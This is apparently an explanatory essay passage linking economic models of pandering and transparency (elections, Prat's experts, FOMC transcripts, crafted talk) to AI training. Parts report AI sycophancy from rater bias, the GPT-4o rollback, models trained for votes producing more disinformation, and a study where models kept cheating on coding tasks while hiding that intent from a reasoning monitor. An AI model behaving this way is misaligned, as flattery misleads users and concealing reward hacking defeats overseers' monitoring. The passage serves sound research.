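Snyder describes a later model, by Scott Ashworth and Shotts, in which news coverage can make pandering worse, though it might be expected to help by raising q. Even unbiased commentators make mistakes, so an incumbent may avoid a good but unpopular policy for fear that commentators will wrongly condemn it. Voters reward a popular choice without proof that it was right but need proof before they forgive an unpopular one, so the popular policy is safer for her when the truth may not come out.

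In Devdariani's version of the model, voters choose how much effort to put into learning a policy's result, and they generally put in more after an unpopular policy. This can discourage pandering, but it can also lead a strong incumbent to choose the popular policy because it attracts less scrutiny.

### When unelected officials do better

If elections cause pandering, the public might be better off with unelected officials. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) compares elected officials, called politicians, with unelected ones, called judges, though most of the argument also applies to appointed bureaucrats. In this model, every official knows which policy is right, but some have other aims, such as favouring an interest group. Officials therefore pander to look as if they share the public's interests, whereas in the 2001 model they pander to look competent.

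The public needs two decisions, one before an election and one after it, and in the basic version it learns nothing about the first result in between. Let p be the chance that the popular option is right and s the chance that an official shares the public's interests. The expected number of right decisions is

- 2p if the public decides both questions by referendum,
- 2s if a judge decides both,
- p + s if a politician decides and values staying in office more than getting her preferred policy now.

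The politician takes the popular option before the election and the option she prefers after it. Her expected number of right decisions is the average of the referendum's and the judge's, so one of those two is always at least as good. If p is 0.6 and s is 0.7, the expected number is 1.2 for the referendum, 1.3 for the politician and 1.4 for the judge.

Politicians do better when they care less about office, because they act on their own views from the start and voters learn something from their choices. Voters replace anyone who takes the unpopular option, since such officials are more likely to have aims that differ from the voters' own. The expected total is s[1 + s + 2p(1 − s)], or about 1.44 with the same numbers, slightly higher than the judge's total.

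Feedback also strengthens the case for elections. Suppose a politician values staying in office three times as much as getting her preferred policy now. If there is less than a one-in-three chance that voters will learn the policy's result before the election, she may always pander. If the chance is higher, she chooses the right policy before the election even if she would prefer another. Maskin and Tirole call this "forward-looking pandering", because she is trying to do what voters will approve of once they know more. It is close to what Mansbridge calls anticipatory representation.

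Judges have the advantage over politicians when the public knows little about the right answer, evidence is hard to gather and results take a long time to appear. A politician who will take the popular option anyway has little reason to gather evidence. Judges may also protect minorities better when the popular option could seriously harm them. In *Ideology and Information in Policymaking*, Morelli and Van Weelden add that politicians are more likely to pander on divisive issues, where their choices tell voters more about whose side they are on.

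But without elections, a judge who doesn't share the public's interests can ignore them twice. The advantage of removing elections depends on s being high, and the model assumes that officials know the right answer.

Pandering can be so damaging that voters would prefer an official who openly disagrees with them. Kartik and Van Weelden (2017), in *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections*, argue that an official with known views has no reputation to protect and can respond to the facts. Their example is Richard Nixon, who could go to China because he was a known anti-communist, whereas a more moderate president might have worried about seeming soft on communism.

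Not all election models predict that competing for approval will make candidates pander to what voters already believe. In *Information Revelation and Pandering in Elections* (2024), candidates with private information have an incentive to "anti-pander", meaning they overreact to that information in the policies they propose.

### Evidence from US presidents

Canes-Wrone and Shotts tested some of these ideas in a 2004 paper on 235 budget issues that presidents acted on between 1972 and 1999. They compared each decision with polls on whether the public wanted more or less spending. According to a summary by Newswise, a press-release service, presidents and the public agreed 51% of the time. Agreement was above 90% on health, crime and Social Security, but 32% on defence spending and foreign aid.

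Public approval of the president mattered only when an election was near.

| Next election | President's approval | Relationship with popular decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Distant | Any | None |
| Near | Below 50% | Higher approval made popular decisions more likely |
| Near | 60% or above | Higher approval made popular decisions less likely |

Presidents of average popularity followed public opinion most closely before an election. This fits the model well, because these presidents were in the closest races. A very unpopular president had to hope for a major policy success, while a very popular one could annoy some voters and still win.

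It is harder to explain why health care and crime were among the issues on which presidents followed the public most. Voters encounter both in their daily lives, so they should find it easier to see whether policies in these areas work, which would reduce pandering in the model. One explanation is that people know more about familiar issues, so the popular policy is more often the right one. Maskin and Tirole similarly assume that familiarity raises p, the probability that the popular policy is right. Another explanation is that voters care more about these issues and punish disagreement more severely.

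Agreement with the public is not evidence of pandering by itself. A president who raises health spending may believe in it, and the data do not include the president's private information. Canes-Wrone (2005), in *Who Leads Whom?*, studied presidents from Eisenhower to Clinton and found that they rarely catered to the public unless they already agreed with it. The 235 decisions come from only six presidents, so a few unusual presidents could strongly influence the results. The evidence is stronger for the prediction that close elections increase responsiveness than for any estimate of how often presidents pander.

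### Raters as voters

In training on human preferences, the rater plays the role of the voter. The popular option is the answer that fits the rater's view, and the challenger is the other answer in the comparison. The chance q corresponds to the share of answers whose correctness the rater learns before choosing. A rater who can run code may learn whether it works, but may have to judge two explanations of a tax law by how convincing they sound.

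Suppose that a user holds a false belief and one answer agrees with it while the other corrects it. Raters who can't tell which answer is right choose the agreeable one 60% of the time, and raters who can tell choose it 5% of the time. Overall, they choose it with probability

0.6(1 − q) + 0.05q = 0.6 − 0.55q.

The agreeable answer wins more than half the time when q is below about 0.18. As with voters, this threshold depends entirely on the assumed numbers, but a developer could measure those numbers by giving some raters the correct answer before they choose.

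Raters may also check answers unevenly, because they have more reason to look up an answer that contradicts them than one that agrees with them. Voters in Devdariani's model similarly look harder at unpopular policies. Raters would then check false agreement less often than answers that correct them, even if the average q were fairly high.

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues ran an early test of whether raters favour agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises their finding that raters in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising answers against preference models (the reward models described earlier) sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. These results concern raters and models from several years ago. They show that approval can reward agreement over accuracy, but not that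 it always does or that current training data have the same bias.

### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

A slight preference among raters can produce a large change in a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the two stages separately: how raters' choices shape the reward model, and how optimisation then changes the language model. If optimisation works perfectly, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

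π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is again the starting model, r the reward and β the penalty for drift. Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

Suppose that raters choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time, as they would in the example above if q were about 0.09. The reward model then learns to score agreeable answers ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, higher than corrections. Suppose also that the model originally agreed with the false belief 30% of the time, and that all agreeable answers get one score and all corrections get another. Training then has the following effect.

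| What raters prefer | Agreement before training | After weak optimisation (β = 0.5) | After strong optimisation (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, 55% of the time | 30% | 39% | 76% |
| Correction, 55% of the time | 30% | 22% | 5% |

The same process makes the model more sycophantic in one case and less in the other. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of problems in evaluating language models, this result shows that bias in the comparison data determines whether RLHF increases or reduces sycophancy.

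Real answers vary in quality, so Shapira and colleagues state the condition more generally. Agreement increases exactly when, under the starting model, it covaries positively with the exponential weight in the formula. Under weak optimisation, this means agreement increases when agreeable answers score higher on average than corrections. Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter most, so a few exceptionally well-rated agreeable answers can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

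The starting model's confidence matters too. If it had agreed with the false belief only 1% of the time, the strong optimisation in the first row would have raised agreement to about 7%, not 76%. Sycophancy should therefore increase most on questions where the model was already unsure. A similar effect occurs when developers have the model write several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, instead of retraining it.

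The mathematics assumes an ideal optimiser, which real training only approximates. Shapira and colleagues also ran experiments with different models and datasets, and found that reward gaps were common and caused the model's behaviour to drift in every configuration they considered. Their measure of sycophancy covers only agreement with false beliefs. The covariance result would apply equally to a model's position on immigration, but someone would have to measure whether raters reward politically matching answers.

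### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 illustrates how this might happen. The company first said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. In the longer post described earlier, it added that the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

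People usually rate an answer soon after reading it, before they have acted on it. Someone who gets enthusiastic support for a bad business plan may press thumbs-up months before the business fails. In the pandering models, q is the probability that voters learn how a decision turned out before they vote. The equivalent probability for users is close to zero for the kind of advice where the result matters most.

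The company also said that its standard evaluations looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but that some expert testers felt something was off. It released the update anyway. A model that pleases users too much tends to do well when it is tested on whether users like it, so the user trial could not have been an independent check for that problem.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and it said the combination may have been responsible. It did not publish an experiment that removed each change in turn, so the episode doesn't prove that the thumbs signal caused the problem.

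### Training models to win votes

In a more controlled experiment, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the choices of simulated voters. The models wrote campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates. GPT-4o-mini played 20 voters with different personas, who each chose between two statements.

The researchers used 1,024 candidates for training and another 1,024 for testing. In one version of the training, the model learned to reproduce the statement most voters preferred. In the other, it also learned to predict the voters' thoughts about both statements. GPT-4o then checked the test statements for disinformation and populist rhetoric.

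| Model and training | Gain in vote share | Disinformation, before and after | Populism, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning statements | 2.4 points | 5.7% → 7.0% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, statements and voters' thoughts | 3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Llama, winning statements | 4.2 points | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Llama, statements and voters' thoughts | 4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |

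Both problems increased in all four cases, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. The paper's headline figures can mislead readers about the trade-off because they come from different models. The 4.9-point gain in votes is Llama's, while the relative increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism come from the version of Qwen that gained only 2.4 points. In absolute terms, disinformation rose by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

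The simulated voters chose based on their persona and the two statements. They did not see the candidate's biography, so unlike the model that wrote the statement, they couldn't check the statement against it. This is close to the case where q is zero, and the result is what the pandering models predict. But the experiment did not vary what voters could check. Giving some voters the biography would test whether better information reduces the disinformation.

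Training models to win approval did not always make them less truthful. When El and Zou trained the same models to write popular social media posts, disinformation nearly tripled in one version of Qwen but fell in both versions of Llama. Their only test with human participants used sales pitches, not campaign statements. People preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gains in simulated approval carried over to people to some extent in that task. The experiment rewarded statements that pleased the majority of a mixed audience, so it is evidence about flattering the average listener, not about telling liberals and conservatives different things.

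### Where the comparison fails

An official who panders is looking ahead to an election, but training can lead a model to agree with its users without the model looking ahead or wanting approval. Similarly, if voters always replaced legislators who disagreed with them, they would end up with a legislature that sincerely agreed with them.

Predictions about which answers win approval should therefore carry over to models better than predictions about strategy. A president with a large lead can make an unpopular decision and still win reelection, but a model has no approval rating to protect it. The closest equivalent is a comparison in which the rater disagrees with one answer but chooses it because it is much better in other respects. If that is right, agreement should influence training most when the two answers are otherwise evenly matched. Researchers could check this in existing preference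 data.

A theory of advice may describe chatbots better than a theory of elections does. *Pandering to Persuade*, by Che, Dessein and Kartik, analyses an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a client who can also reject them all. The adviser shares the client's interests, except that he places no value on that outside option. He may therefore recommend a project that looks attractive to the client even when both would be better off with another. Like the adviser, a chatbot has no election to win, and its user can always ignore it. But the adviser chooses his words strategically, while training may reward a model for the same behaviour even if the model has no strategy.

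Models may also lack the private knowledge that an official ignores when she panders. A model that repeats a user's mistake may never have learned the right answer. Shapira and colleagues exclude errors that a model would make without a hint of the user's view, as Sharma's group did in its test with poems. Training a model to agree may even reduce its incentive to work out the answer, just as Maskin and Tirole's politician won't gather evidence she doesn't intend to use.

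Finally, many political questions are about values and have no result for anyone to learn. Voters may eventually find out whether a border policy reduced illegal crossings, but not whether it struck the right balance between compassion and control. For these questions, q is undefined rather than low, and showing raters more facts would not by itself stop them from rewarding answers they already agree with.

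## How transparency can increase pandering

In the pandering models, voters always see which policy an official chose, though they may not learn how it turned out. In economists' terms, the voter is a principal and the official is the agent who decides on the voter's behalf. **Action transparency** means that the principal sees what the agent chose, and **consequence transparency** means that the principal sees how the choice turned out. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Andrea Prat (2002) asked whether principals are better off seeing the choice, and showed that action transparency can lead an expert agent to ignore what she knows.

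### An expert who ignores her own evidence

In Prat's model, an expert makes a decision for a principal. The right decision depends on a fact about the world, and the expert has private evidence about that fact. Her evidence is more reliable if she is able, but neither she nor the principal knows whether she is. Afterwards, the principal estimates her ability from whatever he has observed, and then keeps or replaces her. She cares only about keeping her job.

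The example that opens Prat's analysis can be applied to fund management, one of his applications. Suppose a fund manager can either keep the usual portfolio or bet on a new trend. There is a new trend half the time, and half of managers are able. Able managers always notice a real trend, but when there is none, half the time they think they see one anyway. Less able managers think they see a trend half the time, whether or not there is one.

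If managers follow their impressions and the investor sees both the portfolio and the result, he will estimate the chance that his manager is able as follows:

| Manager's choice | There was a new trend | There was no new trend |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on a trend | 67% | 50% |
| Usual portfolio | 0% | 50% |

The zero is there because able managers never miss a trend. Betting on one is better for a manager's reputation if the trend is real, and no worse if it isn't. A manager who thinks nothing has changed has a two-in-three chance of being right, but she bets on a trend anyway because doing so gives her an expected reputation of 56%, compared with 33% for sticking with the usual portfolio. Once investors expect this, a bet no longer suggests ability, and in the only stable outcomes, managers ignore their impressions and all make the same choice.

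Now suppose the investor sees only whether the year was good or bad. The chance that the manager is able rises to 60% after a good year and falls to 33% after a bad one. (Prat's paper gives two-fifths for the bad year, but his assumptions imply one-third.) The manager now does best by being right as often as possible. If she thinks nothing has changed, the usual portfolio gives her an expected reputation of 51% and a bet gives her 42%, so she chooses the usual portfolio, as the investor would want.

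Action transparency hurts the investor in two ways in this example. His manager makes the right decision 50% of the time instead of 62.5%, and he learns nothing about her ability, because able and less able managers behave identically. If he could see only results and replaced managers after a bad year, the chance that his next manager was able would rise from 50% to about 56%. The second harm is surprising, since people usually watch somebody's decisions to find out how able that person is.

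The manager does what an able manager would be expected to do. Prat calls this behaviour conformism, although the manager isn't copying other managers or following public opinion. In the political models, the action expected of a competent official is often the popular policy, because competent officials choose it more often than others do.

The result depends partly on how well experts know their own ability. In Prat's example, if managers know for certain whether they are able, there is an equilibrium in which the able ones follow their evidence and the others bet on a trend about 92% of the time. But if their self-assessment is right less than about 64% of the time, there is still no equilibrium in which their choices reveal anything.

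### When seeing the choice is harmful

Action transparency doesn't always do this. Let *h* be the chance that a manager senses a trend when there is one, and *f* the chance that she senses one when there isn't. The subscripts A and L stand for able and less able managers, *h̄* and *f̄* are averages over all managers, and *p* is the probability of a trend. Suppose that sensing a trend is the better sign of ability and that the investor always learns the result. Managers can then follow their evidence in full view of the investor only if

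(f_L − f_A) / (h_A − h_L) ≥ [p / (1 − p)] × (f̄ / h̄).

The left side compares two advantages of able managers, avoiding false alarms and spotting real trends. In the example they have only the second advantage, so the left side is 0, the right side is 0.67, and honest behaviour breaks down. If able managers raised a false alarm only one time in six, the left side would be 0.67 and the right side 0.44, and honest behaviour could continue. The investor would then benefit from seeing the portfolio, because he would get the same decisions and learn more about his manager.

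The danger arises when one choice makes an expert seem much cleverer than the other. Prat points out that this is also when the principal most wants to see which choice the expert made. A promise not to look is therefore hardest to keep when it is most valuable. For example, after an honest manager has a bad year, the investor could learn a lot about her ability from her portfolio. If she had bet on a trend, there would still be a 50% chance that she was able, but if she had stuck with the usual portfolio, there would be none.

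It is safer for the principal to observe choices when they also see results more often, because an expert who pretends to have seen something risks exposure. The table applies Prat's condition to both versions of the example to show how high the chance of the investor seeing the portfolio can be while managers still follow their evidence.

| Chance that the investor sees the result | Able managers have false alarms half the time | Able managers have false alarms one time in six |
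|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 8% | 59% |
| 50% | 15% | 100% |
| 100% | 29% | 100% |

In the second version, managers whose portfolios are always visible will follow their evidence if the investor sees the result at least 48% of the time. This threshold is similar to the one for pandering, though the two come from different assumptions.

Prat uses this result to explain some existing secrecy rules. Sweden has one of the strongest freedom of information laws, but its citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government implements it. The Council of the European Union met behind closed doors when Prat was writing, and he suggested that voters find its policies harder to evaluate than national ones. These examples fit the theory, but governments have other reasons for secrecy, including some that benefit only the government.

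### Unequal mistakes and advisers who fear looking biased

Consequence transparency can do harm too. Earlier work had found that it could only improve an expert's decisions, but Fox and Van Weelden (*Costly transparency*, 2012) showed that this depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. An expert who wants to look competent tries to be right as often as possible, which is a poor aim if one mistake is much worse than the other.

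Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 30% chance that a bridge is unsafe. Closing a safe bridge does 1 unit of harm, and leaving an unsafe one open does 10. She should close it, since the expected harm is 0.7 if she does and 3 if she doesn't. But she is more likely to be proved right if she leaves it open. If the public will find out whether the bridge was safe, concern for her reputation may lead her to make the worse choice.

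Fox and Van Weelden also considered cases in which the principal already has a strong belief about the right answer. They found that if learning the consequences benefits him, he does even better when he doesn't see the action. Depending on the case, he should observe only the action or only the consequences.

Experts may also worry about looking biased, as in Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001). Suppose that half of a council's advisers are biased and always recommend closing youth clubs, while the other half are honest and recommend closure only when they think it is best, which is half the time. If an adviser recommends closing a club, the chance that she is honest falls from 50% to 33%. If she recommends keeping it open, she must be honest. An honest adviser who thinks a club should close therefore has a reason to recommend keeping it open, if she wants the council to listen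 to her next time.

Learning the outcome helps less here than in Prat's example. If the council always learns whether the advice was right, an honest adviser who recommends closure can expect a reputation of about 44%, still far below 100%. These numbers assume that biased advisers never hide their bias. If some recommended keeping clubs open to seem honest, that recommendation would be weaker evidence of honesty, and honest advisers would be less tempted to make it against their own judgment. The council still loses useful advice from honest advisers, who withhold it so that they can remain useful later.

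### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, provides a rare test of these ideas. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) describes how staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed that nothing from the recordings was kept. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most of them learned that staff had kept nearly verbatim transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones.

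The committee had not asked for this change, so researchers can compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said once they expected publication. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Formal votes understate disagreement on this committee. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, found that between 1970 and 2008, 22% of the recommendations members voiced differed from the final decision, but only 7% of votes did. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, therefore studied the discussions. In 72 meetings held under Greenspan between 1989 and 1997, they found that members became less willing to voice dissent after the change. Their 2004 working paper version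 reports this for both interest rates and the "bias", the committee's leaning on future policy.

Members still disagreed at times. Meade (2005) reports that over the same years, voting members voiced disagreement about interest rates in 11.8% of 728 cases, and non-voting members did so in 19.3% of 477 cases. These figures combine the periods before and after the change, so they don't measure its effect.

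Disagreement can also fall from one period to the next because economic conditions are calmer, rather than because members are conforming. Iaryczower and colleagues studied a longer series of meetings and adjusted for staff forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment. They estimated that governors' rate of disagreement with the chairman fell by about 10 percentage points, from 29%, and that the presidents' rate fell by less.

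After 1993, the regional presidents also favoured lower interest rates when unemployment in their region was high compared with the national rate. Before 1993, this relationship was not statistically significant. As regional unemployment rose from its lowest to its highest level in the data, the typical president's recommendation after 1993 moved from 0.14 percentage points above the adopted rate to 0.14 points below it. The presidents may have been trying to please a local audience that could now read what they said, but they may also have been representing their regions more faithfully.

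### Better preparation and more conformity

Hansen and colleagues looked for both benefits and costs of transparency. Members who know that outsiders will read what they say have a reason to prepare more thoroughly, but also a reason not to stand out. The researchers analysed 149 meetings from 1987 to 2006, using an algorithm that sorts words into topics by how they occur together. To separate the effect of transparency from changes in the economy, they compared less experienced members with more experienced ones before and after November 1993. The change should have affected less experienced members more, because they have more of a reputation to build.

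They found signs of both effects, in different parts of the meeting. In the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for in advance, less experienced members used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics. In the discussion of interest rates, which comes after the chairman has stated his preference, these members interjected less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

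Hansen and colleagues weighed the two effects by measuring how much each member's choice of topics influenced what colleagues later discussed. Less experienced members became more influential after the change, especially with Greenspan. The researchers concluded that the benefit of better preparation was at least as important as the harm from conformity.

That conclusion assumes that influence is a sign of useful information. A member could also become influential by raising topics that the chairman already cared about. The measure doesn't show whether the committee set better interest rates.

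Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate the quality of decisions directly, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings. They found that transparency made correct recommendations more likely overall, but less likely in booms. They assumed that preparation mattered little because members have large staffs, and attributed the gain mainly to members hiding their policy biases to look competent and impartial, rather than to better preparation. Their result depends heavily on their model, since nobody can directly observe which recommendation was correct.

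Both studies favour transparency on balance, even though disagreement fell. They don't refute Prat's theory, which leaves out effort and accepts that action transparency can help in some cases. The five-year delay may also have made publication less harmful, because by the time outsiders read a member's argument, they can compare it with what happened to the economy. The 1993 change introduced only one length of delay, so it can't show how much the delay matters.

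Some of the debate could also have moved to unrecorded conversations outside the meeting. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that Greenspan met governors individually beforehand. But he was less likely to do this with the presidents, who worked in other cities, and the results were stronger when they analyzed only the presidents.

### Grading a model's answers and its reasoning

Human raters see a model's answer but often not its consequences, and in Prat's model these are the conditions most likely to produce conformity. If raters expect a knowledgeable assistant to sound confident and to share the view of educated people like themselves, training will favour confident answers that match that view, whether or not the model's information supports them. Scoring results should create less of this pressure, because a program that passes a thorough set of tests gets the same score whether or not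 it looks like an expert wrote it.

The work on unequal mistakes suggests that scoring a model on its results has a limit. If a developer rewards a model for how often its medical advice is right, the model may learn to say that a symptom is probably harmless, which is usually true. The score has to reflect how much harm each mistake does, as well as how many mistakes there are.

Morris's theory implies a different danger for politically neutral models. If graders penalise answers that look partisan, a model may learn to leave out accurate findings that favour one party, just as the honest adviser avoids recommending closure. A developer could check for this by asking factual questions with well-established answers, half the answers favouring one party and half the other.

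Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can check this text for signs of a problem, such as a remark that the user is conservative and would prefer a different answer. They may also be tempted to reward the model for reasoning that looks sound.

In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher Nguyen describes how similar demands affect human experts. He starts from Onora O'Neill's argument that people who must justify themselves in public will invent reasons to give the public. Nguyen argues that experts may go further and start to do only what they can justify to non-experts. His example is Charity Navigator, which for years rated charities mainly on how little they spent on administration. Charities competed for better ratings by cutting staff and other costs, sometimes until they could no longer work effectively. Nguyen does not conclude that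 experts should work in secret, since scrutiny also exposes corruption and bias.

Either effect could occur in a model. Rewarding plausible reasoning might change only the reasoning, so that it no longer reflects how the model reaches its answers. Or it might also shift the answers towards those that are easy to justify to a grader.

An experiment at OpenAI found evidence of the first effect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks that it could sometimes pass by cheating, while a second model checked its reasoning for signs of cheating. When the second model's judgment was made part of the reward, a moderate amount of training could help, but with too much, the first model kept cheating and its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. The researchers advised developers not to apply strong training pressure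 directly to a model's reasoning. Developers can follow this advice by hiding the reasoning from the automated graders that set the reward.

This corresponds to both of Prat's losses, since the behaviour remained bad and the reasoning became less useful for detecting it. But the experiment concerned cheating on programming tasks. A similar experiment on political questions would have to measure whether a model's answers still varied with the user's identity after its reasoning had stopped mentioning that identity. A paired-prompt audit could measure this without relying on the model's account of its answers.

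Prat's investor decides whether to keep the manager, so anything he sees can affect her incentives. A developer, by contrast, can let researchers read a model's reasoning while keeping it out of the reward. But this separation is hard to maintain, for the reason Prat gave. When researchers find a serious problem in the reasoning, the developer will want to train the problem away, and the quickest method may be to penalise the reasoning that revealed it. Even without an automated grader, repeatedly retraining a model until its reasoning looks acceptable selects for how the reasoning looks.

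## Using polls to choose words rather than policies

In the models of pandering, an official whose preferred policy is unpopular must give up either the policy or some votes. Jacobs and Shapiro, in *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), argue that American politicians often try to avoid this choice by keeping the policy and using polls and focus groups to find words that will make the public accept it. Jacobs and Shapiro call this "crafted talk" and say it simulates responsiveness, because the politician seems to be following the public while pursuing her own aims.

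A politician who panders gives voters a policy she thinks is wrong, while one who crafts her talk gives them a policy she believes in but may mislead them about it. Jacobs and Shapiro dislike the word "pandering" because they think politicians should generally do what the public wants. They allow exceptions, such as Franklin Roosevelt's decision to arm merchant ships before the United States entered the Second World War.

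### From policy to slogan

The politician first chooses a policy, guided by her own convictions and by the activists and donors who might back a rival in the next primary election if she compromised. Pollsters then test arguments, phrases and symbols on voters, and the politician and her allies repeat the most successful ones. Politicians "don't use a poll to reshape a program, but to reshape your argumentation", according to a description that Jacobs and Shapiro attribute to both Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, and Dick Morris, who polled for President Clinton. Consultants may prefer to describe their work this way because it makes their clients look less weak than following polls would.

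Repetition works mainly by priming, which here means drawing attention to particular standards for judging a policy. Suppose a voter rates a health plan +2 for covering more people and −1 for adding bureaucracy. If coverage gets 70% of the weight in her judgement, her overall rating is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. If months of talk about "big government" reverse the weights, her overall rating falls to −0.1 and she turns against the plan, even though she still rates each effect the same.

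The last step is to influence press coverage, over which the politician has much less control. Her opponents are testing phrases too, and reporters look for the motives behind both sides' messages. Jacobs and Shapiro argue that the resulting coverage of conflict and strategy made the public distrust major reforms. Opponents of a new policy only have to make people uncertain, so crafted talk has worked better against new policies than for them.

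### The Clinton health plan and the Gingrich Congress

Clinton's attempt to reform health insurance in 1993 and 1994 is the main case in the book. Jacobs and Shapiro found that ideology, personal preferences and the demands of political allies determined the plan, while the White House used polls to decide how to present it. Public support fell by roughly 20 percentage points between September 1993 and the following summer. Jacobs and Shapiro attribute the fall to the political conflict and press coverage of it, which shifted people's attention from the good of the country to what they might personally lose.

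Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, and the new Speaker of the House, Newt Gingrich, tried to cut planned spending on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, to help pay for a tax cut. According to Jacobs and Shapiro, the Republicans also pursued unpopular goals, tested their language carefully and failed. In both cases, politicians had overestimated how far they could move public opinion.

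These failures support the claim that politicians weren't simply following polls, but they also show the limits of crafted talk, since the public wouldn't accept the policies however well politicians chose their words. *Do politicians pander?* (2000) argues that the book's own cases show public opinion constraining policy more than its authors admit.

Clinton's later behaviour is another difficulty for Jacobs and Shapiro's argument. As the Claremont Review of Books points out, their book describes how he moved toward the middle of public opinion on welfare and the federal budget after his party's defeat in 1994. Jacobs and Shapiro expect politicians to become more responsive to voters when a presidential election is imminent, much as Canes-Wrone and Shotts found. But if Clinton's shift began soon after the 1994 defeat, it started too early to be a brief exception before the 1996 vote.

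In The American Prospect's *Guise and Pols*, the pollster Daniel Yankelovich accepts the trend but objects to the sharp line between what politicians want and what the public wants. He argues that voters know their values but often haven't worked out what those values imply for a complicated policy, so leaders have to propose options before voters can choose. On this view, some of the people who abandoned Clinton's plan had learned about its drawbacks. Jacobs and Shapiro consider people manipulated if they end up with opinions they would reject given the best available information. This test is reasonable but hard to apply to an issue like health reform, where experts disagree too.

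### How often policy matched the polls

Jacobs and Shapiro also counted how often government policy changed in the direction the majority wanted. *Study shows Clinton ignored public will*, Knapp's student newspaper report on their research, gives figures for welfare, crime, Social Security and health care. The public wanted a change in policy in 38 cases from Clinton's first two years, and the government acted accordingly in 14 of them (37%, though Knapp reports 36%). The figure for Ronald Reagan's second term was 67%.

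The drop is large, but it measures what the government did, not how politicians used polls. A president might follow public opinion and still see Congress block the bill. Jacobs and Shapiro reply that Clinton generally based his policies on his own convictions. Their interviews with more than 100 people who had worked in or advised the White House and Congress are better evidence for crafted talk than the percentages are.

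The choice of cases could also matter, because counting only those where the public wanted change leaves out those where it was content and the government did nothing. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) shows that researchers who studied only policies on which rich and poor disagreed drew misleading conclusions about whose preferences the government followed. This criticism concerns a different comparison, so it doesn't refute the 1990s figures, but it is another reason to select cases carefully.

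### The German government's unpublished polls

It is hard to tell whether polls change what politicians say, because politicians rarely reveal which polls they have read. In Germany, however, a lawsuit by a member of the Green Party forced the government to grant access to opinion research reports that its press office had sent to Chancellor Angela Merkel and her cabinet between 2009 and 2013. Hager and Hilbig, in *Does Public Opinion Affect Political Speech?* (2020), compared 125 of these reports with more than 20,000 government speeches, articles and press releases.

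A crisis could prompt both a poll and a speech, so simply comparing polls with speeches would be misleading. Hager and Hilbig compared what politicians said just before and just after a report arrived. They argue that the exact day of arrival was close to random, because it depended on public tendering and on how long the survey took. Reports did not arrive more often before elections or parliamentary sessions, and reports on prominent topics did not arrive sooner.

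Let *X* be the number of days from a report's arrival to a speech, negative for earlier speeches, and let *D* be 1 for speeches after the report and 0 for those before it. Leaving out control variables, the researchers estimated

Y = α + τD + β₁X + β₂DX,

where Y measures how closely the speech matches the report. This fits one line to the speeches before the report and another to those after it, and τ is the jump between them on the day it arrived. The method is called a regression discontinuity design. Speeches closest to that day count most, and those more than about three weeks away don't count at all.

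The first outcome was how similar a speech's wording was to that of a report on the same broad topic, on a scale from 0 to 1. This similarity rose by 0.014, or 0.14 standard deviations, from a typical level of about 0.13. Hager and Hilbig interpret this as a change in what politicians chose to talk about. For example, a speech on the economy might spend more time on taxes and less on growth.

The second outcome was each speech's agreement with public opinion, which assistants rated from −3 to +3 without knowing whether the speech came before or after the report. Agreement rose by 0.2 points, a little over half a standard deviation. This result challenges Jacobs and Shapiro most directly, but it comes from only 214 pairs of speeches and reports.

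Two checks support the idea that the reports caused the change in wording. The reports had no detectable effect on speeches about unrelated topics. In parliament, government members' speeches moved toward the reports by 0.036 with control variables included, while speeches by opposition members, who had not received the reports, showed no statistically significant change. But the opposition estimate was 0.019, and the two estimates are too imprecise to establish that they differ, so events in the news could explain part of the shift.

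### Whether both findings can hold

Hager and Hilbig cite *Politicians Don't Pander* as finding little evidence that public opinion affected Clinton's rhetoric. But the book's central claim is that politicians rely heavily on polls to shape their rhetoric, in support of policies they don't change. Crafted talk of this kind would produce changes in wording and emphasis, while changes in position are harder to reconcile with it, so whether the findings fit the book's claim depends largely on which kind of change the ratings measured.

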